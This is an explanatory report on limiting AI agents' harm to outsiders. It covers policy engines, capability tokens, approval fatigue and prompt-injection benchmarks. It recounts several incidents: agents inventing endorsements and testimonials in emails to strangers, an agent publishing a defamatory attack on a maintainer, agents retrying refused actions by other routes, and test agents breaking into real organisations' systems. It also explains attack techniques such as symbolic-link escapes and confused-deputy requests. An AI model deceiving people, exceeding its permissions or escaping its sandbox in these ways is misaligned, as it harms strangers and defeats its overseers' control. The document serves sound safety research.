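The new policy must not allow anything that the old one refused. Restricting Slack messages to one account meets this condition. Adding the email tool does not, so that change needs approval even if the planted instruction has fooled the model that writes the policy. A firm can have a person decide, or set Progent to accept or refuse all such changes.

Firms can also write fixed rules that apply to every task. Shi and colleagues mention an organisation's rules on data, a developer's limits on sensitive tools and a user's protection of personal information, with an order of priority among them. The organisation, developer and user are all on the agent's side of any exchange. A firm could add rules to benefit the people its agent contacts, but those people cannot add their own.

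The automatically written policy wouldn't protect them either. Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless and grants whatever the request needs. If a user asked for a sales pitch to 500 strangers, the model would probably write a policy that allows 500 emails.

### What the tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, which place malicious instructions in material an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work. The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its ordinary tasks. Except where noted in the table, OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies, and Progent accepted every request to widen a policy, as a careless user might.

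| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, careful person reviewing policies | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the rules as without them. With a simpler defence that removed whole tools regardless of the arguments in each call, the agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the defence either blocked a tool the task needed or left it open to the attacker. Attacks aimed at the policy-writing model raised the attack success rate only slightly.

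These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures without Progent are a poor guide to how often current models follow planted instructions. The reduction is more informative because the check works the same way whichever model proposes the call. The reduction still depends on the policy, though. Most of the failures on ASB occurred because the policy-writing model allowed attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that Progent's guarantees hold only if the policies are correct and complete.

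AgentSpec, a rule language from Singapore Management University, makes the opposite choice about actions that no rule anticipates. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules that each have a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. This guards against sending the money to a different Bob. Other responses include stopping the agent, running a substitute action and having a language model re-examine the plan.

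AgentSpec allows an action that triggers no rule, whereas Progent blocks a call that matches no rule. A missing rule can therefore let a harmful action through in AgentSpec or block useful work in Progent. Wang and colleagues report that hand-written AgentSpec rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of hazardous actions, and AgentSpec would have allowed the rest by default.

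AgentSpec has an advantage for protecting outsiders because programmers can define their own conditions. Checking whether someone is a family member, for example, requires a record that is not in the tool call. Progent's published rule language compares a call's arguments with fixed values, so a firm that wanted to check changing records would have to build the lookup itself.

### An email that passes one policy and fails another

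Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, give the basic condition behind such controls. Software allows action a by agent i if and only if

cap(a) ⊆ Kᵢ

Here cap(a) is the set of capabilities the action requires, and Kᵢ is the set the firm has granted the agent. Capabilities can include services, addresses, ranges of values and rate limits. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, but the condition is useful for comparing policies.

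A hypothetical firm sells inventory software to shops. Its AI sales agent has an email tool that takes a recipient, a subject, a body and attachments. The agent finds Ana Ruiz's email address on her bakery's website and sends her a pitch. It attaches the firm's public brochure and signs the message "Tom". This is the agent's 212th email of the day. In March, Ruiz had answered a pitch from one of the firm's human salespeople with "Please don't write to me again."

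Policy A protects the firm. It forbids any email that has material from confidential files in its text or an attachment that is not on an approved list, and it allows everything else. The pitch contains nothing confidential and the brochure is on the list, so the software sends the email.

Policy B protects recipients, and the same email breaks all four of its rules.

| Rule in policy B | The email to Ruiz | What the software needs to check it |
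|---|---|---|
| Write only to people who wrote first or opted in | She did neither; her only message was a reply to a pitch | Records of incoming mail across the firm, and of who agreed to receive what |
| Send at most 50 emails a day | It is the 212th | One count of recipients shared by all the firm's agents and accounts |
| Disclose that the sender is automated | The signature is "Tom" | The final text, or the ability to add a sentence to it |
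| Respect refusals | She asked the firm to stop in March | A firm-wide list of refusals, including informal ones and those made by phone |

Under the condition, the email requires permission to write to Ruiz and to send one more message today. Policy A grants both permissions because it doesn't limit recipients or volume, while Policy B grants neither.

Policy B is also harder to apply correctly. A simple check for Ruiz's address in the firm's incoming mail would find her refusal and treat her as someone who had contacted the firm. The software must check who began the exchange and what it was about. It must also prevent the agent from editing the opt-in records, or an agent under pressure to reach more people could add them itself.

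Enforcing the daily cap requires a count of earlier calls. Progent's rules can limit the number of recipients in one email by checking the length of the recipient list, but the published language has no way to keep a count across calls. A firm would need another program to keep the count and withdraw permission at the limit. If five copies of the agent each kept their own count, together they could send 250 emails a day.

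Disclosure is the easiest of the four rules to enforce, because the software can add a standard sentence disclosing automation to every email instead of working out whether the text already does so. The framework by Paduraru and colleagues supports this by letting software rewrite an action as well as allow or block it.

Refusals are harder because people express them in ordinary language. "We're fine for now, thanks" might mean never or next year. A language model or an employee has to interpret it, and the firm must decide which mistake it would rather make. Treating doubtful replies as refusals spares recipients unwanted emails but loses the firm some sales.

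A rule on the email tool also doesn't block other ways to reach Ruiz. An agent with a browser could paste the pitch into the contact form on her website. Progent's default error message would even encourage it to look for another tool. Stopping the agent or asking the user would be a better response to a breach of policy B. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then saw the agent carry on with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

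The firm has much less reason to adopt policy B than policy A. Policy A protects the firm's own secrets and relies on records it probably keeps already. Policy B requires the firm to connect mailboxes, sales records and refusals, mostly to save strangers from unwanted email like that sent by agents in the AI Village experiment. The firm still gets some benefit from policy B, because mail providers may start treating its messages as spam if enough people complain, and anti-spam law in some places requires parts of the policy.

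### Harm inside a permitted scope

A firm can also limit an agent through its credentials, for example by giving it a token that works only for certain actions on certain targets. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests what such a limit prevents. Its agents ran on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a tool for deleting files. In the main trials, the surrounding software held a token that the models never saw and that permitted deletion only inside one temporary folder.

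Each agent then received a message that carried a valid signature but contained an attacker's request to delete something. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker without authority relies on a program that has it. The software compared every proposed deletion with the token's scope. Leong recorded the files before and after each trial, so the results did not depend on the software's own record of what it had blocked.

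The agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the software stopped every attempt. In 34 of these, the path led through a symbolic link, a shortcut that sat inside the folder but pointed outside it. A check that read only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, so even a correctly written limit can fail if the software doesn't check where the path leads.

When the attacker named a target inside the folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials (74%). The token permitted those deletions, and the software had no way to detect that the firm did not want them. The original set-up cut off some of Claude's output. When Leong raised the output limit, the agent deleted the target in 36 of 42 trials.

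The zero out of 83 shows that the code worked on these cases, but an attacker who adapts to it might still defeat it. The 31 out of 42 is a rough figure because the trials reused a small set of messages. Leong worked alone, no code accompanies the paper, and nobody has independently replicated the results. Still, the result within the permitted scope does not depend much on the exact rate, because a scope check cannot detect why the model proposed a call.

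The files in the experiment belonged to the agent's own side, but the same reasoning applies to outsiders. A token that let the sales agent write only to people who had opted in would have stopped the email to Ruiz, but not a message telling an opted-in customer that a rival firm loses its clients' data.

### Harms that fit in a rule and harms that need judgement

Rules work well for harms that depend on volume, recipients or payments, because software can check these using the call and a few records. It can count messages, look up an address or hold an order above $500.

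Even these limits protect outsiders only if someone designs them to. Payment rules usually protect the payer. AgentSpec's rule, for example, protects a user from paying the wrong Bob. A spending cap would do little for a vendor who receives forty small orders by mistake. A cap on the number of orders would help, but the buyer's finance department may not think to set one.

An email containing the agent's claim about the rival passes policy B if it goes to a customer who opted in, early in the day, with a proper disclosure. But whether the claim wrongs the rival depends on whether it is true, which can't be determined from the tool call. Defamation also depends on how readers would understand the words and on the law that applies.

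A firm could require evidence, such as a source for every claim about a named company. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe software that releases a high-risk action only when the required evidence is present and current. They state that this check does not establish that the evidence is true or that the outcome will be correct, so a firm using it would catch a claim with no source but not one with a bad source.

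Whether a message is a nuisance depends on who receives it. One software maintainer may welcome a careful bug report from an agent but resent the tenth, and another may want none. Capping the number of messages is a reasonable substitute for judging each one, although it will sometimes block a welcome message or allow an annoying one.

Firms can also write blunt rules for harms that take judgement to recognise. For example, a firm could require approval before the agent sends any email that makes a claim about a person or company other than the recipient. Pattern matching could find many of the names, but it would also hold back harmless messages such as "Your colleague Dr Lee suggested I write."

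A second language model could sort these cases better, but with less certainty. AgentSpec can already have a model re-examine a planned action, but the text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewing model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools by whether they affect only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. The model agreed with human labels 86.9% of the time on 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the instructions. Such labels could help a firm find the tools that need rules. But they describe what a tool can do in general, so the email to Ruiz and a birthday greeting would get the same label.

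### People who approve by habit

When software cannot judge an action, the firm can ask a person to approve it, but this works only if the person reads the request. The 93% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent is not enough to show carelessness, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine. Yan's experiment is more informative because it included actions the user had not asked for.

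Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. Another relied on a language model to review actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

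The people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than either of the other groups, by 20.1 percentage points compared with individual approval and 14.5 compared with automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

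The 140 rules, at four per person, imply 35 people and 245 unwanted actions, so about 60% of those actions ran. The group that judged every action separately let through roughly 40%. Approval was therefore useful, but it was a weak barrier even over a day of 18 actions, and a busy agent may produce far more requests than that.

Other evidence suggests that many users stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants reported choosing "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, some by turning on a mode that skips approval prompts. In 31, some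 of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance because it showed a routine command that ran a script containing harmful code. Reports of damage leave out the approvals that went well, so these figures show how review fails but not how often it fails.

Fatigue is one explanation for repeated approval, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may also approve out of habit or pressure to deliver work, rather than growing trust in the agent. A person with a deadline has a reason to approve even after reading the request.

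That reason is stronger when the possible harm falls on someone else. Suppose a salesperson must approve or refuse the email to Ruiz. Refusing takes time and may lose a sale, while approving annoys Ruiz for a moment, which the salesperson will probably never hear about. Courtesy or fear of embarrassment might still lead the salesperson to refuse, but a typical prompt would show the address and the text, not the request in March or the 211 emails already sent that day.

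Yan's results do not show how people would handle this case. The study counted an action as unwanted if it went beyond the user's request, and the salesperson requested sales emails. People might catch an agent that exceeds its instructions but still approve a requested action that harms a stranger.

A firm that wanted approval to protect outsiders could add the missing facts to the prompt, such as "She asked us to stop in March." It could also give the decision to someone without a sales target. It would also need to tie each approval to the exact message, because an approval may cover an earlier version of an action rather than the final one, as Wu and colleagues note. A salesperson might approve a polite draft to one customer, and the agent might then change the text or add fifty recipients.

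Paduraru and colleagues suggest that a firm might require human approval for sending email, making payments and deleting data. For the sales agent, that could mean 212 prompts a day, and nobody is likely to read that many carefully. If software enforced policy B first, at most 50 emails would remain, and the firm could ask a person to check only those that make claims about someone else. Progent similarly reduces prompts by requiring approval only for policy updates that widen the agent's permissions, which were 6% of updates on AgentDojo.

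### What the benchmarks count

Progent's results on AgentDojo and ASB measure whether an attacker can take over an agent and whether the agent still does its job. An attack may well hurt outsiders, for example if the attacker uses the agent to send them malicious links. But neither score would count the email to Ruiz as a failure, because no attacker was involved and the agent did what its user wanted.

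The AgentDojo tests originally included two attacks that come closer. Each misled the agent into choosing a legitimate hotel other than the one it should have chosen, which would harm the user and the hotel that lost the booking. Shi and colleagues excluded both from their experiments as outside Progent's scope, because the agent was permitted to book hotels and rules on tool calls cannot distinguish a fair choice from a manipulated one.

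Research on agent security more generally has a similar focus. Deng, Gui and Zhang's survey, *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), sorts threats into six groups, including malicious prompts, poisoned memory and tampered models. All six are ways of attacking an agent or the systems it relies on, and there is no separate group for harm that a working agent does to strangers.

Some benchmarks cover harm to other people. Paduraru and colleagues describe AgentHarm as a measure of harmful behaviour in multi-step tasks, and group it with tests of misuse. Misuse often harms outsiders. But testing whether an agent will carry out a harmful objective does little to show whether it will be inconsiderate in pursuing an ordinary one, such as selling software.

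AgentSpec's driving tests are closer to that situation. They use FixDrive, a set of scenarios in which an automated vehicle breaks traffic law on an ordinary journey. Traffic law exists largely to protect other road users, and a vehicle can break it without a malicious instruction. Hand-written AgentSpec rules produced full compliance in the tested scenarios, and rules written by o1 prevented violations in five of eight. The test was possible because traffic law already defines drivers' duties to others fairly precisely, so a simulator can check whether a vehicle obeys red lights and right of way.

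An equivalent test for email would need a similar standard, and policy B could provide one. The benchmark could give an agent a sales task and a simulated population in which some people have opted in, some have refused and most have never heard of the firm. It would count unwanted messages, undisclosed automation and false claims as well as completed sales. If the benchmark counted only sales, an agent could score higher under policy A than under policy B simply because it wrote to more people.

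## Agents that wrote to and about strangers: AI Village and the matplotlib dispute

The unwanted email to Ana Ruiz was hypothetical, but in late 2025 agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the American non-profit Sage, sent strangers many real ones. In February 2026 a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its work. Both operators gave their agents broad goals and open internet access, and neither required a person to read messages before they went out. The two cases are useful for studying why people adopt controls because Sage ran its agents under its own name, while the coding agent's operator stayed anonymous.

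### Emails about a benefits tool and a puzzle game

Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer and Gmail account, can install any program, and shares a group chat with the other agents. Sage gives the agents a new goal most weeks and then rarely intervenes, because it wants to see what they do by themselves.

In autumn 2025, one of the agents' goals was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the four Claude agents then promoted it to charities. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle like Wordle, so the agents built a puzzle and wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts.

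Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

Most of the emails contained false statements. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and two of its representatives separately declined to use the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents then exaggerated this claim further with each email. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally, although Opus 4.1's own notes recorded the refusal. The agents also made up testimonials and user numbers to promote the puzzle.

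Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sent seven emails, all accurate. Seven is too few to show that a better choice of model would have solved the problem, since most of the Claude agents' puzzle emails also began accurately and became less accurate after five to ten messages.

The false claims could have misled the recipients, and they presented Heifer as endorsing something it had refused. Sage described the episode in an article about whether language models lie, published on 21 November, but did not yet tell the agents to stop.

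### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 25 December Sage set the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and the agents began thanking well-known programmers by email. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails and drew complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum.

The angriest response came from Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the logs that Sage publishes. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his GitHub contributions, which reveals the author's email. About six minutes after logging the address, the agent reported that it had sent the message. Pike wrote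 in a public post that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry.

The email to Pike had few of the faults of the autumn batch. It disclosed that an AI system had written it, named the project and gave a web address. Its account of Pike's work appears accurate. It would have met the disclosure rule in hypothetical policy B, but broken the rule that an agent may write only to people who wrote first or opted in.

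Willison thought Sage had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. He argued that everyone expects agents to make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them send people unsolicited email without human review.

### From an instruction to an approval tool

Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village and directs Sage, replied within days. Sage had changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email and sent them the same instruction as a message. Binksmith believed the emails had wasted little of anyone's time but conceded that Sage should probably have made the change during the poverty goal. He said the agents were complying so far.

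Willison at first thought that instructing the agents was too weak a control, since Sage could disable their mail accounts. He then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register a free account elsewhere, so Sage would have to instruct the agents anyway.

Rules on tool calls would also have been hard to apply, because the Village agents mostly use the Gmail web page. The tool call that sends an email there is a click at screen coordinates, with no recipient for a rule to check. Sage could instead have held each outgoing message in the mail system until a person released it. An agent could still have used a contact form or a new account, but the emails to Pike and the charities would have waited for review.

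By June 2026 Sage had begun requiring agents to get approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. The agent uses a tool to submit the recipient and the text, and Sage approves the message only if it expects the message to provide "substantial value to the human recipient". According to Binksmith, Sage introduced this step because the agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be or did not consider the recipient at all. Agents do not need approval to answer someone who wrote first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

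This control is better suited to protecting strangers than most approval steps, because the reviewer has no sales target to meet and judges the message by its value to the recipient, which software cannot easily check. But it still depends on the agents' obedience. Sage tells them to use the tool, and they are told not to send the message if the request is denied. Binksmith describes nothing that would block an agent that skipped the request.

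It is unclear whether the unsolicited emails stopped, because Binksmith gives no figures for compliance. Researchers could find out from the agents' transcripts, since Sage has released more than a year of them. Some public outreach continued. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed for donations to Doctors Without Borders on a section of the Effective Altruism Forum for bots. Sage may have approved this, or may not count the section as a website for people.

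The reviewers' work is probably growing too. In July 2026 AI Village listed the same approval rule, but the listed running time had risen from four hours a day in June to eight. The main Village had 27 agents by late summer, and reviewers supervising that many may begin to approve by habit.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents that maintainers struggled to review. The project had responded by requiring a human who could show that they understood each change.

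In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers and shape each agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal under the policy. He gave another reason in his second post on the affair. He had set the task aside for new programmers to learn on, and describing it had taken him longer than writing the code himself would have.

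The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him. In the post, it blamed his decision on insecurity and prejudice and, Shambaugh writes, presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. It later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

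The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. This is one person's informal count, but it suggests that the harm depended on which version people read first. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says that Shambaugh told his story at a "tremendous cost to his privacy."

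The matplotlib dispute began with code that the maintainers would not have used anyway. They later decided that the improvement varied too much between machines to be worthwhile.

### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves part of Shambaugh's fourth post, which quotes the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, propose the fixes to the projects, schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and blog often about its work.

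The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack and had not read it before the agent published it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that when the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

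The operator took the precaution of running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* says that an agent that can email real people or post on other people's websites "isn't sandboxed anymore".

SOUL.md contained a limit that should have covered the attack. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent was instructed not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, while everything else was "fair game". Other lines were instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to support free speech. The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines. The attack shows that a general instruction to behave well may achieve little when more specific ones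 encourage a fight.

No outsider can confirm that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh first thought it entirely possible that a human had directed it, but later believed the operator's denial. Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that an operator could easily prompt it to do so while staying in full control. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a reason for doubt, which is that people had done a great deal of posing as AI on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The operator also had an obvious interest in denying responsibility.

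Shambaugh argues that whether the operator wanted the attack matters little to the victim, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. The operator's intent matters more when choosing a control, because an approval step would have given a careless operator a chance to stop the post, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

Shambaugh had little redress. Before the operator came forward, he could only publicly ask whoever ran the agent to contact him. He eventually received an explanation and an apology that began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep its account visible as a record. The account is no longer active, but it is unclear whether the operator or GitHub was responsible. His most effective remedy was probably his own writing, which gave readers his side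 of the dispute.

### Who could have prevented the harm

AI Village could have prevented nearly all of this by having a person read each first message to a stranger before it was sent. If each review took two minutes (an invented figure), 300 emails over ten working days would take an hour a day. Sage spends roughly $10,000 a month on computing and infrastructure, so the cost would have been noticeable but affordable. Reviewers would also have seen the invented endorsements before the agents repeated them in dozens of messages.

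MJ Rathbun's operator had an even simpler option, which was to have the agent keep a private log instead of a blog. The blog existed so that the operator could read what the agent was doing rather than receive messages from it, and a log would have served that purpose without publishing anything about anyone.

An allowlist would not have helped, because the agent needed GitHub for its ordinary work and its website was on GitHub's hosting service. The finer rule suggested earlier, which lets an agent write only to projects under its operator's control, would have blocked the proposal to matplotlib and the comment linking to the attack. But it would have allowed the attack itself, because the agent published it from its own account.

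| Party | AI Village emails | Matplotlib attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Review first messages to strangers | Keep the blog private, or read each post before publication |
| Agent framework | Sage runs its own and could build in a check | OpenClaw could require approval for public posts by default |
| Model supplier | Train models to consider whether a stranger wants the message | Train models to refuse to write personal attacks |
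| Email or code host | Google could slow mail to new recipients | GitHub could remove the post or suspend the account |

A default safeguard in OpenClaw would have reached many operators who never think about strangers. Instead, the standard SOUL.md encouraged independence, with instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. Operators can still delete any safeguard, since they run the software on their own machines, and Shambaugh points out that no central party can shut these agents down.

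Model suppliers can act even when the operator does nothing. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their own websites. But the operator switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Suppliers' reputations may also suffer when someone else's agent misbehaves. The email to Pike named "Claude Opus 4.5" as its sender, and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

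Hosts mostly act after a post or email has gone out. GitHub cannot easily tell an unfair blog post from a fair one before someone complains, and a mail provider that slowed every message to a new recipient would inconvenience many ordinary users.

Matplotlib's policy gave its maintainers a quick reason to reject the code, though a volunteer still had to open and close the proposal. The policy could not control what the agent published on its own website. Shambaugh wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun largely to teach future agents that might read the page how to contribute better. The reply is in effect a prompt instruction from a third party, and an agent's operator can override it without knowing it exists. The maintainers were still discussing how to handle agents when Shambaugh published his first post. The Decoder's report from the time mentions no change by OpenClaw or the model suppliers.

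### What an open-ended experiment may ask of strangers

Sage has a serious defence of letting agents contact the outside world. It wants to know how well they can perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and Binksmith argues that these tasks require interacting with real people. In the reply quoted in Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, he also defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

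The autumn emails showed that an agent with a refusal in its notes still wrote in email after email that the charity endorsed its tool, a finding that a more controlled test might have missed. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026) makes the larger claim that the Village had already shown many of the dynamics behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. AI Village's own team made this comparison after reading OpenAI's account, and it is much easier to find earlier examples of a known failure than to predict it.

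Willison agreed that the experiment was an interesting test of leading models, but he objected to it taking up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. In his view, the decision to contact a stranger and take up their time must remain with a human.

Sage's approval tool largely meets this objection, and the experiment continues. Sage can still study what the agents try to send, because each request contains the full text. It loses some unplanned replies, such as Heifer's two refusals. Volunteers could supply some of these, and by August 2026 Sage was running a second Village, with 11 agents, that was open to humans.

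### Whether a reputation makes the difference

The two cases suggest but do not establish that an operator with a reputation to protect adopts a limit quickly and an anonymous one does not. Sage changed its prompt within days of Pike's complaint. The anonymous operator left the agent running while the story spread, and Shambaugh suspects that they had become too interested in the experiment to stop it.

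The borne share was probably close to zero for both Sage and MJ Rathbun's operator, since neither is known to have compensated the people affected. Their own expected losses differed. Sage's emails named the project and Sage publishes its logs, so Willison could identify which agent emailed Pike and the minute it did so. Sage also depends on goodwill. *My pitch for the AI Village* announces a decision to donate $100,000 and guesses that AI safety funders should provide about $4 million a year. A reputation for spamming respected programmers could put such support at risk. MJ Rathbun's operator had little to lose while anonymous.

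However, Sage had the same reputation and donors to protect in November, when it published examples of its agents' false claims about a real charity, yet it imposed no limit for another five weeks. Binksmith said Sage acted in December because Pike reacted strongly and the public response was more negative than Sage had expected. Concern for its reputation seems to have made Sage answer complaints, but it did not lead Sage to protect recipients before a famous one complained.

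Which operator responded faster also depends on the starting point. Sage was faster after the first public complaint, but it took more than a month from the first harm it could have known about to write one instruction. The anonymous operator ended the experiment within about a week of the first harm they could have known about. That operator also apologised while remaining anonymous, which a concern for reputation alone does not easily explain.

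Other differences could explain what each operator did. Sage could add a sentence to a prompt and carry on, whereas stopping MJ Rathbun meant giving up the project. The harms also differed, and Willison considered the attack on Shambaugh significantly worse than the thank-you notes. Neither operator was a commercial firm, which might lose customers after bad publicity but may also earn money from unsolicited messages and be slower to give them up. Two incidents are too few to separate these influences. A better comparison would take operators of the same kind, some identifiable to recipients and some not, and record which limits they had before anyone complained.

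Agents were still writing to strangers in September 2026. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email from a self-described autonomous Claude agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. According to the email, the agent's operator had given it three rules, none of which limited whom it could email: not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human in certain circumstances.

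## How OpenAI and Anthropic came to restrict their own agents' internet access in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. By late October Anthropic had ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI was training its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages. The cases give unusually good evidence of how often outsiders notice harm from agents, because both companies keep records of their agents' runs and searched them afterwards.

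These incidents all happened in tests, in training or in the companies' internal use, and none involved a customer's agent. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the company ships with its products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided.

### Break-ins during tests

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test, after the limits on the test environment failed. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

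OpenAI responded by pausing every run on its research machines in which an advanced model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company then assessed the remaining work piece by piece before letting it resume.

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from another machine. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment,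 which an outside company called Irregular had built, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

One model obtained a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

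The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, but the barrier that would have protected outsiders was missing. Anthropic later wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test needed an effective limit on what the model did with that access rather than better isolation.

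### New limits in August, and a failure in September

On 18 August OpenAI described wider restrictions. SecurityWeek reports that any work involving code from a model now had to run in stronger sandboxes, and that OpenAI had redrawn its network boundaries so that one compromised job could not by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company had previously concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, partly because these could involve sensitive systems, and had not monitored every job in which a model used tools.

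Anthropic set out its own changes on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new classifier, a program that sorts activity into suspicious and acceptable, looks for attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices:

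- Run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
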